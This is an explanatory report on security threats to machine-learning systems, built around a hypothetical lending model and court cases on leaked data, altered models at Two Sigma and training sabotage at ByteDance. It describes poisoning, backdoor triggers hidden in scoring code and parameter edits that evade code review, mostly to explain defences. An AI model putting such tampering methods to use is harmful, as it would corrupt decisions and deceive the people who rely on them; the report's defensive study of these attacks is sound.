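# Security threats to machine-learning systems: stolen data, manipulated decisions and ransomware

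## What an attacker can gain from a machine-learning system

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. Engineers collect past cases whose outcomes they know, and a training algorithm, rather than a person, finds a rule that fits those cases. That rule is the model. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, card companies use them to stop suspicious payments, and social networks use them to take down banned images. A machine-learning system is the model together with the databases, programs and servers around it and the accounts of the people who run them.

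A machine-learning system faces the same attacks as any other computer system, such as password theft and file copying. It also faces attacks that work only because it learned its decision rule from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, covers these data-based attacks and leaves ordinary break-ins to other catalogues. The owner of a model has to worry about both, since an attacker will presumably use whichever is easier.

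### How a lender builds and runs a model

A hypothetical lender makes loans of 10,000 dollars each. It has records of 200,000 past loans, totaling 2 billion dollars, and receives 50,000 applications a year. Its pipeline is the chain of systems that turns those records into decisions.

The pipeline starts with data collection. Application forms, credit files and payment records flow into one database, with a row for each loan. Each row holds the features, or model inputs, which here are the applicant's income, yearly debt payments and years at the current address. It also holds a label, which is the known outcome, "repaid" or "defaulted". Together the rows are the training data. Labels come late, because a loan made in March may not default until the following winter, and applicants the lender turned away never get one.

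In training, the algorithm sets the model's parameters (engineers also say weights), the numbers that fix what the model outputs for a given input. This lender uses logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, and ends up with four parameters:

log-odds of default = −2.2 + 4 × (debt payments / income) − 0.03 × (income in thousands) − 0.1 × (years at address)

The odds of default are the chance that the borrower defaults divided by the chance that they don't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A log-odds of L corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). Heavy debts raise the score, while income and a settled address lower it. If the debt ratio stays the same, an extra $10,000 of income multiplies the odds of default by about 0.74.

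The lender approves an application when the predicted probability of default is below 10%, which means a log-odds below about −2.2. The constant at the front of the formula is also −2.2, so an applicant gets the loan when the other three terms add up to less than about zero.

Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 dollars a year, pays 18,000 on existing debts and has lived at the same address for two years. Her debt ratio is 0.45, and her score is −2.2 + 1.8 − 1.2 − 0.2 = −1.8, which is a probability of about 14%. The lender refuses her because her score misses the cutoff by 0.4 in log-odds.

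Before a version of the model goes live, staff test it on loans kept out of training. If it passes, they put it in the model registry, the store from which the live system takes its approved models. Makers of large models also save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters, during and after training. Once the lender's model is live, the work is automatic. When an application arrives, a program works out the features, the model scores them, and a payment goes out if the score is below 10%. Each month the lender retrains the model on the old rows plus the loans whose outcomes have since become known, and the new version replaces the old one.

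*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for securing machine-learning operations, lists eight roles involved in the work, from business managers and data engineers to the staff who respond to incidents. Most of these people probably need access to the data, the code or the running model to do their jobs.

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, divides the AI life cycle into six stages, from planning to monitoring. The agencies see a risk from the supply of data at every stage, and a risk of deliberate tampering from the start of data collection. They also call for new verification whenever new data or user feedback goes into the model, which for this lender means every month.

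### The data and the decisions

Training needs the records in one place, which also makes them easier to steal. Analysts then extract data for experiments and send samples to contractors, and may leave old tables undeleted. Each copy holds the same incomes and debts as the original, often with weaker protection. In an essay for the technical publisher O'Reilly about ordinary predictive models like this one, Patrick Hall observed that at many companies employees, consultants and contractors can access the training data with little oversight.

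Results are also worth stealing. A forecast of a company's sales is worth money to anyone who can trade on it before the market knows. The lender's model is valuable because it contains what the lender learned from 200,000 loans, some of which lost it up to 10,000 dollars each.

The decisions are valuable because they release money, goods or trades, sometimes without human review. The American lending marketplace Upstart (2026) reported about 1.5 million loans worth $11 billion for 2025, and describes more than 90% of its loans as fully automated. For personal loans, "fully automated" means that Upstart's staff do no work from the first rate request to the funding. For car loans and home-equity credit lines, the term covers only the steps up to approval, because local rules and outside parties can require a person to act before the money is released.

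Upstart is an extreme case. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of British financial firms, found that 75% of them already used AI. But only about one use in 50 involved fully autonomous decisions, while 55% involved some automated decision-making, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, a news report on the survey. These figures count uses and don't measure how much money each one handles. A single use can be a loan model that runs a million times a year. The invented lender uses one model to decide on loan requests worth 500 million dollars a year.

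### What theft, manipulation and ransomware break

Security engineers sort harm into three types: loss of confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (correctness) and availability (access to the system when people need it). Stealing the lender's records breaks confidentiality, and manipulating its decisions breaks integrity. Ransomware breaks availability by encrypting files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. In double extortion, the attacker also steals copies of the files and threatens to publish them, which breaks confidentiality too.

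Vassilev and colleagues use the same headings, except that they write "privacy" for confidentiality, because researchers in the field apply that word both to leaks of training data and to leaks of a model's own details. They then classify each attack by when it happens, what the attacker controls and how much the attacker knows. These are the main names:

| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | What it breaks |
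|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion attack | Changes an input so that a finished model gives the answer the attacker wants | Control of the input | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Changes training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants | Control of some training data | Integrity, or availability if the model becomes useless |
| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger | Usually control of training data and of later inputs | Integrity |
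| Membership inference | Works out from a model's answers whether a given record was in its training data | Permission to query the model | Confidentiality |
| Model extraction | Builds a copy of a model from its answers to many queries | Permission to query the model, many times | Confidentiality |

An attacker who can access a model's parameters can change the model directly, without tampering with its training data. Vassilev and colleagues also classify this as poisoning.

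A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and look at the answers. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a defence holds up in the worst case. Many real situations fall in between. For example, anyone who fills in the lender's form learns which features it asks about, and only the parameters stay secret.

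The scheme owes much to a taxonomy that a group at Berkeley first published in 2006. The Berkeley taxonomy classifies attacks by whether they influence training or only exploit the model as it stands, whether they let harmful things in or keep harmless things out, and whether they aim at one case or many. These three distinctions give eight kinds of attack. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) then showed how the distinctions affect who moves when in a game between attacker and defender, and which of the model's mistakes harm the defender most. Its running example was a spam filter that retrains on new mail. A spammer who is planning a campaign first sends innocent messages built from the same words, so that the filter learns to treat those words as harmless. The attack works only if the filter retrains on these messages before the campaign starts. A lender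 that retrains its model every month is open to the same kind of attack, though the label on a loan takes far longer to arrive than the label on an email.

Sources use "availability" in different senses, which can cause confusion. Barreno and colleagues usually use "availability attack" to mean one that makes a filter block harmless things. In that sense, a lending model that has learned to refuse everybody is unavailable even while every server runs normally. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* uses the word more broadly, covering both a flood of requests that takes a whole system down and tampering that leaves a model too inaccurate to be useful. In reports of ransomware, "availability" has its everyday sense of people being able to get at their files or machines.

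The attacks in the table also interact in practice. In their survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) treat data and models as the two basic assets and argue that damage to one spreads to the other. For example, poisoned data can make a model more prone to membership inference, and an extracted copy of a model can help an attacker recover training data. But they also cite work in which a backdoor made a model harder to extract.

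### Who would attack the lender

A loan applicant seeking 10,000 dollars controls only her own form and sees only whether the model approves or rejects it, so almost her only option is to alter the application. One success costs the lender one loan at most. The losses grow if the trick works for anyone who copies it, and Hall warned in his O'Reilly essay that people who learn to pass as the right sort of customer may share the method.

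An employee may have access to the training data, the scoring code, the parameters and the registry. Hall described an insider who alters labels so that the model learns to award large loans to people like the insider, and another who changes the live code so that an unusual combination of values brings an approval. Friends, or strangers who pay the insider, could then borrow money they don't intend to repay. The same employee could instead copy the customer table and sell it, which takes less skill. One of Hall's checks is to run the model on the company's own employees, consultants and contractors and look for anyone who does suspiciously well. *Security for Machine Learning*, a later O'Reilly chapter for practitioners, puts insider manipulation of data or software first in its list of threats.

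A supplier may provide the lender's credit files, its software or the whole model. In the Bank of England's survey, a third of AI uses came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022. The top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported. A supplier seldom has a reason to ruin a paying customer, but it could gain by keeping the customer's data for its own purposes, or one of its employees could sell it. The bigger worry is probably that somebody breaks into the supplier and reaches many of its customers at once.

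An outside criminal wants something to sell or hold to ransom, and needs no knowledge of machine learning for either. A fraudster can use two hundred thousand records of income and debt regardless of what the lender does with them. This lender's records also matter more than its model for ransom. Anyone who wrote down the model's four parameters can restore it in a minute, but if the lender loses the records and has no backup, it cannot retrain the model next month. Ransomware aimed at models would do much more harm to a company whose checkpoints hold weeks of expensive computing.

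A competitor would like to know the lender's rule because it would show which borrowers the lender wrongly turns away and which it undervalues. The competitor might also want the lender's model to get worse. Public examples of companies doing this to each other are scarce, and the two in *Security and Privacy* are accusations. In 2011 Google accused Microsoft of training its search engine on Google's results. Google had set up fake results for made-up words, and a few weeks later Microsoft's search returned the same results. In 2015 an anti-virus company alleged that a competitor had uploaded harmless files as viruses to make the accuser's product raise false alarms.

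### Where the evidence comes from

Some of these attacks are much easier to notice than others. Ransomware comes with a demand for money, but the owner of a copied table may never find out, because the original is still in place. *Security and Privacy* describes model extraction as having few public cases, but as quite possibly common among competitors and often undetected. Any count of known attacks therefore over-represents those that are easy to notice.

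Court and regulators' records are the most reliable source on who did what and how much money changed hands, at least when the accused admitted the facts or a court tested them. A complaint or a settlement without admission is weaker evidence. These records cover only people who could be caught, named and brought to court, so they tend to overrepresent employees relative to strangers abroad. They can also appear years after the event.

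Incident and forensic reports are quicker, and the good ones trace the attacker's route step by step. But the writer is often the victim, who has reasons to keep the report short, or a security company that sells protection. Investigators also tend to look for stolen files and broken machines, and may never have checked whether anyone altered a model.

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the model, the data and the attacker's access, so they can measure exactly what an attack does. The results may not apply in practice, because a real attacker may never get the same access. *Security and Privacy* also warns that demonstrated attacks are often brittle, tied to one model and one setting, and that essentially all the sophisticated evasion attacks in the news came from academics showing feasibility. Experiments still carry more weight here than in cryptography. Vassilev and colleagues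 point out that cryptographers can often prove a method secure under certain conditions, but nobody has such a proof for the widely used learning algorithms. Defenders therefore mostly adopt methods that have worked in tests.

Surveys are the best source on how common a practice or problem is because they reach many organisations at once. The answers depend heavily on what the question counts, as with the British figures for autonomous decisions. Respondents can also report only the attacks they noticed and are willing to admit, so a firm that did not notice an attack is counted with those that had none.

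## Court cases on trading with leaked results

When a company announces weak sales, its share price tends to fall within minutes, and anyone who bet on a fall the day before makes money. The announcement makes the sales figure public, so a thief has to use or sell it before then.

Under American law, a company's unreleased results are material non-public information, meaning that the public doesn't have them and they would matter to an investor. Trading on such information isn't always illegal. For example, an investor may estimate a shop's sales by counting the cars outside and trade on that estimate. The offence usually lies in how the trader got or used the information, such as by breaking into a computer or using an employer's confidential data for private trades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, brings civil cases to recover money, and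 the Justice Department brings criminal cases.

The thief can expect a profit without being certain of the result, as long as the leak shows that it is more likely than the market price implies. If a bet costs p dollars and pays one dollar when some event happens, a trader with good reason to put the chance at q expects to make q/p − 1 dollars on every dollar staked. At a price of 5 cents, a leaked draft that makes the event an even chance gives an expected profit of $9 per dollar staked. If the price were already 50 cents, the same draft would give no expected profit.

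### Sales estimates from Capital One's card data

Nan Huang and Bonan Huang, who are not related, were data analysts in the fraud department of Capital One, a large American card issuer. Their database recorded the card activity of millions of customers. In its notice of the trial verdict, the SEC (2016) described hundreds, if not thousands, of keyword searches unrelated to the analysts' work. By searching for a retailer, they could add up its sales to Capital One cardholders before it published its quarterly figures.

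The complaint covered searches on at least 170 listed companies between November 2013 and January 2015, according to *Jury Convicts in Big Data Insider Trading Trial* by Integrity Research, a consultancy to the investment-research trade. In February 2014, Nan Huang analysed card purchases at Cabela's, an outdoor-goods retailer, and paid $51,890 for put options, which gain value when a share price falls. A day later Cabela's reported a 10% drop in sales. The shares fell about 8%, and he sold the options for $107,950. An option costs much less than the share it is tied to, so an 8% fall in the share price could double his money. The pair also profited from good news, making more than $377,000 in one day that June when the restaurant chain Chipotle beat expectations.

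Bonan Huang settled, and Nan Huang went to trial in Philadelphia. His lawyers did not dispute that he had broken his duty to Capital One, but argued that the data was not material because it covered only 1% to 3% of sales at the companies he traded. The jury found him liable in January 2016.

The statistics support the jury. If a retailer makes 10 million sales a quarter and 2% of them are to the bank's cardholders, the bank's data cover 200,000 purchases. If the amounts vary about as much as their average, the chance error in the change between quarters is only about half a percentage point, far smaller than a 10% fall. Real errors would be larger, since the same people shop repeatedly and one bank's customers may differ from everyone else. But differences that stay the same every quarter mostly cancel out when the analyst compares quarters, and the analyst can use past announcements to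 correct for the rest. The defence's argument would be much stronger for a small shop, where 2% of sales might be a few dozen purchases.

The reported profits differ between proceedings. The SEC's 2015 complaint alleged that Bonan Huang and Nan Huang made about $2.8 million on $147,300, a return of roughly 1,800%. Bonan Huang settled for more than $4.7 million without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC (2016) announced in February 2016 that the civil court had then ordered Nan Huang to give up $4.4 million and pay a penalty of twice that amount plus interest, for a total of $13.5 million. In the criminal case, the Justice Department's *Insider Trader Who Abused His Position at Capital One Pleads Guilty* (2023) gives profits of over $1.4 million for Nan Huang and over $3.1 million for the whole conspiracy.

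The criminal case against the former Capital One analyst came late because he had left for China within days of losing his job in 2015. He stayed there until April 2023, when he was arrested at San Francisco airport. A judge sentenced him to two years in prison in February 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Former Capital One Analyst Sentenced for Insider Trading* (2024).

Capital One discovered the searches itself and fired both men. The SEC could estimate the number of searches, so the database presumably kept a log, which somebody could have read much earlier. Fraud analysts have reasons to look up a retailer, since thieves often use many stolen cards at the same shop. They have less reason to look up 170 listed companies with no fraud case open, especially just before earnings announcements. A program that matched each search to a fraud case would probably have caught this within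 weeks. Capital One could also have shown its fraud analysts individual transactions but hidden company-wide totals, which would have made the estimates much slower to build.

### Announcements stolen before publication

The Capital One analysts had to work out the sales figures, but other thieves have stolen finished announcements. Companies send their press releases to newswire firms, which distribute them at an agreed time. From 2010 to at least 2014, hackers in Ukraine broke into newswire firms and passed unpublished releases to traders, who paid them a share of the profits. In August 2015 the SEC charged 32 people and companies, alleging more than $100 million in illegal gains.

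According to the SEC, in May 2013 a company sent a newswire a release lowering its own forecasts, and the newswire published it 36 minutes later. Traders began betting against the shares ten minutes after the company sent the release, and they made $511,000 when the news came out. Holding releases for a shorter time gives thieves fewer chances, but half an hour was enough in this case. Sending the text encrypted and releasing the key at the moment of publication would help more. The SEC credited its analysis of suspicious trading patterns with exposing the ring. The traders had dealt in so many companies just before their announcements that luck was not a believable explanation.

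Hackers next broke into the SEC's EDGAR system, through which companies file their official reports. Many companies first send a test filing to check the format, and some of those tests contained real results. When the SEC filed its case, the insurance trade publication Carrier Management reported that hackers had taken thousands of test filings between May and October 2016, and that traders in the United States, Russia and Ukraine had made more than $4.1 million from the contents, which included about 157 earnings announcements. That averages about $26,000 per announcement, if all the money came from those 157. One of the accused hackers, Oleksandr Ieremenko, already faced charges over the newswire thefts when the EDGAR break-in began.

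The SEC noticed the intrusion in 2016 but learned only in August 2017 that someone might have traded on the stolen data. A rule requiring invented numbers in test filings would have cost almost nothing and made the theft nearly worthless.

It is less clear who was behind the trades. Bloomberg Law's *The SEC Got Hacked* (2025) questioned whether the day traders whom the SEC blamed were responsible, and pointed out that the SEC was both the victim and one of the investigators. Trading records are good evidence of who traded as though they had advance information, but much weaker evidence of how those people got it. Someone who copies a well-informed friend, or has a different source, leaves much the same pattern as someone who bought the stolen file. The 2019 complaint is therefore better evidence that thieves took the filings than that each person it named used them.

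An employee of a filing firm can steal results without breaking in. Prosecutors charged Justin Chen and Jun Zhen, two former employees of a company that helps clients prepare EDGAR filings, in June 2025, and the SEC charged them in August. The SEC (2025) alleges that they traded on clients' mergers and earnings at least 13 times between about January and June 2025, making more than $2 million. That is around $150,000 a time, far more than in the EDGAR case. The SEC's investigators analysed the trades using the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades across the US stock and options markets.

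Prosecutors charged the two men about six months after their first alleged trade, while the Capital One searches went on for more than a year. Faster detection didn't prevent the trades. The firm's staff have to open clients' documents to prepare them, so the firm can restrict access only partly, perhaps by letting each employee see just the clients they work for. Chen and Zhen's employer already prohibited insider trading. A requirement to get approval before every trade, checked against brokerage statements, would have been harder to ignore, though an employee can still trade through a relative's account.

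### Bets on Google's search rankings

In May 2026 American prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, over bets on "Year in Search", Google's annual list of top trending searches. He allegedly placed them on Polymarket, a prediction market where users buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he bet about $2.75 million between October 15 and December 4, 2025, and made a profit of about $1.2 million.

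Spagnuolo allegedly looked at the internal data at least twice and traded soon afterwards, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026). He first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the most-searched person, then switched to the singer d4vd when the internal figures changed. So even a provisional ranking that later turned out to be wrong seemed good enough to bet on. Fortune (2026) reported that he also bet against Pope Leo XIV and Donald Trump when Polymarket's prices gave them a high chance, and that he backed d4vd when the price implied almost no chance. Those bets have the widest gap between q and p.

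Other gamblers noticed him before Google published anything. In chat groups where users look for large, odd trades, people pointed to his account, "AlphaRaccoon", and suggested copying it, according to *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (Allyn, 2026). *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the FBI later traced the account's cryptocurrency payments. The complaint also ties his trades to specific times when he viewed the data, so Google's systems probably recorded who had opened it.

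An FBI official described Spagnuolo's access as "elevated", while Google said the tool was open to all employees. If Google is right, only a red "Google Confidential" banner and the policies that employees had certified they understood protected the rankings. Limiting the unpublished list to the people preparing the campaign would have removed the opportunity for nearly everyone else to trade on it. Company trading rules may also have a gap, since Sidley points out that many cover publicly traded securities and never mention prediction markets.

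It isn't settled whether the alleged conduct was a crime. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the wire-fraud conviction of a former OpenSea executive who had bought digital collectibles that he knew the online marketplace was about to feature. The court held that confidential business information counts as property under the wire-fraud law only if it has economic value of its own to the business. Sidley thinks prosecutors wrote the Google complaint with that ruling in mind, since they emphasized the advertising revenue that an early leak could cost. Google's statement that the data was "marketing material" open to its whole staff makes that argument harder to sustain.

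The separate commodities-fraud charge doesn't require the information to be property, but it raises the question of whether Polymarket's contracts are "swaps", a type of financial contract under federal regulation. In November 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that another platform's sports contracts were not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). In a similar Polymarket case, against a soldier accused of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, the judge left the question for trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). Sidley expects the swap argument to be harder to make against Spagnuolo than against the soldier, because the president's removal could move oil prices, while a search ranking mostly affects Google.

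In July, Spagnuolo's lawyers told a judge that they were considering several defences (Law360, *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*). They moved to dismiss the case in September, and the motion still appeared undecided in early December.

### App Annie and the sale of model estimates

No learned model is known to have played a part in any of these cases except App Annie's. Capital One's analysts used a searchable database and arithmetic. The newswire, EDGAR and filing-firm thefts involved documents, and Google's list was a curated ranking of searches. App Annie sold estimates of how many people downloaded mobile apps and how much the apps earned.

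App makers gave App Annie their confidential figures on the promise that it would combine and anonymise them before feeding them to a statistical model. Trading firms were among the buyers of the model's estimates, because an app's revenue can reveal a lot about its owner's upcoming results. In September 2021 the SEC found that from late 2014 to mid-2018 App Annie had used individual companies' real figures to alter the estimates so that they would be more valuable to trading firms. The company agreed to pay $10 million and its co-founder Bertrand Schmitt $300,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

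The SEC charged App Annie with deceiving its customers and data suppliers, not with trading. The trading firms had bought the estimates openly, and App Annie had told them it had proper consent for its data. Their trades would therefore have looked as if they were based on ordinary research, and a search for odd trading patterns might well have missed the problem.

App Annie's records were a better place to look for altered estimates. If a company stores each of its model's original estimates alongside the version it sells, it could require an explanation for any difference and have a second person approve each change. The same records would also help guard against employees who alter a model for their own benefit, as a researcher at the hedge fund Two Sigma later did.

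Staff had moved an altered estimate towards a number that an app maker had supplied in confidence, so the estimate partly leaked that number. A buyer could learn something about the confidential number without seeing the database. Controls on the raw data would not have stopped this, because the product the company sold revealed the information.

### Leaked forecasts from models

An accurate, early estimate is equally profitable to a trader whether a person or a model calculated it, and the difference probably matters little in law. Nan Huang used partial data to estimate unpublished figures by hand, roughly as a sales-forecasting model does, and a jury found that his information was material. That is only one verdict on one set of facts, and Integrity Research warns that prosecutors can choose the trades that worked and ignore the others. Still, an employee who trades on a forecast that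 the employer's model built from confidential card data would have trouble distinguishing their case from Huang's.

A forecasting model would also make the theft easier to hide. Huang needed thousands of searches, each of which could have exposed him. If Capital One had run a model every night to forecast the sales of all 170 companies, he could have read one table before each earnings season without setting off an alarm that counts searches. The company would have to treat that table as more sensitive than the records behind it and log everyone who opens it.

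A thief can profit from stolen sales forecasts even if many are wrong, so forecast errors give the owner only limited protection. If a bet priced at even odds doubles the stake when sales disappoint and loses it otherwise, a thief whose forecasts are right 60% of the time gains an average of 20% per bet. With 170 companies reporting four times a year, the thief could make 680 bets. If these were independent, the average return would vary by only about 4 percentage points through chance, so a losing year would be very unlikely. The real risk is higher because retailers tend to do well or badly together. The thief would also lose about 270 of the bets, and so would look much less suspicious than someone who is always right.

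The lender with 200,000 past loans faces the same risk if its shares trade on a stock market. Suppose the average default probability its model predicts for existing loans rises from 6% to 8%. Anyone on the data team who sees this knows before the shareholders do that losses are coming.

The comparison has limits. A forecast made entirely from public data may be useful but not a secret that the law protects. A stolen model is also worth less to a trader than continuing access to its forecasts, because the model can't predict much about the next quarter without fresh confidential inputs.

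The people who build a forecasting model can train and test it on quarters whose results are already public, so few of them need to see its forecast for the current quarter. At little cost, the company can restrict that forecast to the handful of managers who use it until the results are announced. Anyone with access should also have to clear personal trades in advance, including bets on prediction markets.

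### Cases that never reach a court

Most of the people in these cases were easy to notice. The Capital One pair's trades returned as much as 13,000%, and AlphaRaccoon bet large sums on a singer almost nobody else backed. A more careful thief could make small trades, accept some losses and stop after a few quarters, or sell the information to a fund that mixes it with many other sources. Such a thief wouldn't stand out in the audit trail, and an employer that doesn't read its access logs wouldn't notice either. Nobody can work out from court cases how many such people there are.

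Charges don't always stop the people they name. Nan Huang stayed out of reach for eight years and might still be free if he had not flown to San Francisco. Ieremenko allegedly helped to break into EDGAR the year after American authorities had charged him in the newswire case. The threat of prosecution seems to do little to deter thieves abroad, so the owner of an unpublished result has to rely mostly on keeping them away from it.

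## Court and regulators' records of changed models and records

The Capital One analysts only read their employer's data. An employee who can change a model, or the records it learns from, can alter its decisions and may profit without selling anything. Public cases of this seem much rarer than cases of trading on leaks. The two main ones concern trading models at the investment firm Two Sigma and the training of AI models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

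### Two Sigma's trading models

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses many forecasts from computer models together to decide what to buy and sell for its clients. Its researchers build the models, which predict how shares and other securities will perform.

In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Two Sigma over how it protected those models. According to the SEC's order, the model code was stored in a protected file, but some of the parameters were in a database that many employees could write to. Staff had raised the problem by March 2019, and the firm took four years to deal with it. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties and voluntarily repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). Because the firm settled, no court tested the SEC's findings, which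 concern the firm and don't establish that any particular employee committed fraud.

Protecting the code achieves little if the parameters are unprotected. At the lender with 200,000 past loans, the code only multiplies each feature by its parameter and adds up the results. Suppose an employee lowers the weight on the debt ratio from 4 to 3 in the parameter table. For the applicant with an income of $40,000 and debt payments of $18,000, the predicted chance of default then falls from 14% to about 9.5%, and she gets her loan. A reviewer who compared the running code with the approved code would find them identical.

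In September 2025, the SEC sued Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma researcher, and federal prosecutors charged him the same day. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 he secretly changed at least 14 models he had created or helped create. He allegedly told the firm that the models were producing unique forecasts, when his changes had made them closely copy those of other Two Sigma models.

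In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu waited until the firm had approved and released his models before changing their parameters. It also alleges that he tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. When the firm discovered the scheme, he allegedly made more changes to hide the earlier ones.

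Wu's alleged motive was pay. He said in a court filing that he earned $4.2 million in 2020 and $2.8 million in 2021. He received about $23 million for 2022, and prosecutors say the changed models inflated that amount.

A copied forecast can look excellent because it is as accurate as the original, but it adds nothing to what the firm already knows. Suppose a firm averages ten models' forecasts for a share, and the models' errors are independent and equally large. If one model starts copying another, the copied forecast makes up 20% of the average instead of 10%, and the average's typical error grows by nearly 10%. The firm still believes it has ten independent forecasts, so it may bet more on the average than it should.

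This would also explain why some clients gained from the changes. Giving a forecast more weight increases profits when it is right and losses when it is wrong. Two Sigma earlier put the unintended gains at $450 million, partly in funds in which its own employees invest, and the losses to other clients at $170 million, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). The SEC now alleges at least $165 million of harm. On the firm's figures, clients as a group came out about $280 million ahead, so a manager who watched only total profit would have had no reason to worry. But the clients who lost money had paid for a different strategy from the one they got.

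In announcing the charges, officials didn't explain how Two Sigma found the changes. West Side Spirit traces Wu's downfall to an anonymous post in January 2023 on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, whose writer showed off a chart of their pay, which reached $23.5 million in 2022. The post spread widely, and people in the industry guessed the writer worked at Two Sigma. The firm suspended Wu that August. Colleagues who saw the post may have looked harder at his models, but seven months is a long gap, and the newspaper offers no direct evidence that the post led to the discovery.

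Wu answered the firm's version in December 2023, almost two years before the charges, in a petition to make Two Sigma name the employees who had talked to investors and journalists. He blamed any loss on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions, ThinkAdvisor reports, and said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. He linked the weak controls to a feud between the firm's two founders. Two Sigma had told regulators in March 2023 that the feud was getting in the way of important engineering projects, so it may have slowed the repair of the database, though this is a guess.

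The SEC's findings support Wu's claim that controls were weak, but they don't establish whether unapproved changes were common. If many researchers altered live models, the lack of approval would be weak evidence that Wu meant to deceive anyone. To prove fraud, prosecutors would then have to rely more on the misleading tests, the claim that the forecasts were unique and the attempted cover-up. The cover-up is relevant because an employee who believes his changes are normal has much less reason to hide them.

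The criminal charges are wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them, and no arrest or trial seems to have followed by early December 2026. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* notes that nobody has proven any of the allegations. They may remain unproven unless he returns or loses the SEC's civil case.

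### Sabotage of model training at ByteDance

In October 2024, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance said that an intern on its commercial technology team had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, according to Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*. The company had dismissed the intern in August, and it told his university and industry associations about his conduct.

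Fortune (2024) described more dramatic rumours, in posts claiming that a ByteDance intern had planted code and altered parameters on a group of graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing in training, and caused up to $10 million in damage. In some versions, the intern sat in meetings about the problem and pretended to know nothing. According to TechNode, ByteDance said that claims of more than 8,000 affected processors and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated, and that its online services and other commercial projects had not suffered.

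A month later ByteDance sued the former intern, whom Insurance Journal (2024) named as Tian Keyu. The company accuses him of altering code to disrupt training, and a Beijing district court accepted the suit, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training* (Xu, 2024) reports that the company asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal noted that a claim this large against an intern was unusual in China. The court's acceptance means only that it will hear the case, and no judgment seems to have become public.

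Nearly all the reliable information about the damage comes from ByteDance. The company had reason to play down the incident in October, because it was competing with other AI companies and wanted to seem secure, but by November it had reason to claim as much as it could prove. The $1.1 million figure is therefore probably closer to the truth than the rumoured $10 million, although it might leave out the cost of delays, which is hard to estimate. Both figures are possible. At $2 an hour each, 8,000 processors would cost $1.1 million in just under three days and $10 million in 26.

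Sabotage like this can last for weeks because training runs also fail or stall from bad data, poor settings or faulty chips, and engineers usually look for those causes before they suspect a colleague. They can check for sabotage by repeating a short stretch of the run from an earlier checkpoint, on clean machines with reviewed code and the same data and random numbers. If the new results differ from the originals by more than rounding error, something on the original machines has changed.

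### Altered records and hidden rules at a lender

Neither case involved a loan. For lending, the usual reference is Patrick Hall's 2019 essay for O'Reilly, which presents its attacks as brainstorming about plausible threats. Hall said he was not a security expert, and he named no real case of either of the two insider attacks most relevant here.

The first is a form of poisoning. Before the next monthly retraining, an insider at the lender could find past borrowers who resemble the insider's friends and switch their labels from "defaulted" to "repaid", so that the model rates such people as safe. This lender's model would be hard to attack this way because it adds up the same three terms for everyone. It can't fit an exception for a small group, so the insider would have to change enough rows to move a parameter for all applicants. A model built from decision trees can learn such an exception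 much more easily.

The lender can easily check for this because its accounts department knows which borrowers paid. If a program recalculates the labels from the payment ledger before each retraining, the insider has to falsify the ledger too, which auditors examine. Hall also recommends studying the residuals, which are the differences between the model's predictions and the actual outcomes. If loans to one kind of borrower keep defaulting after the model scored them as safe, the lender should investigate.

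An insider can also change a single applicant's record instead of the model. If an employee at a credit bureau or bank cut the recorded debt payments of the applicant above from $18,000 to $13,000, her predicted chance of default would fall to about 9% and the lender would approve her. The same edit would fool a loan officer who read the file by hand. A prosecutor could therefore treat it as ordinary fraud or bribery and never mention a model, so a count of convictions for falsified credit files would be a poor measure of attacks on machine learning. Editing the record is also simpler than any attack on the model, and it works at every lender that buys the file.

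Hall's example of the other attack is a rule hidden in the live scoring code. The rule gives a good result whenever the applicant's age is 0 and the years at the address are 99. No honest applicant has those values, so the rule has no effect until an accomplice enters them.

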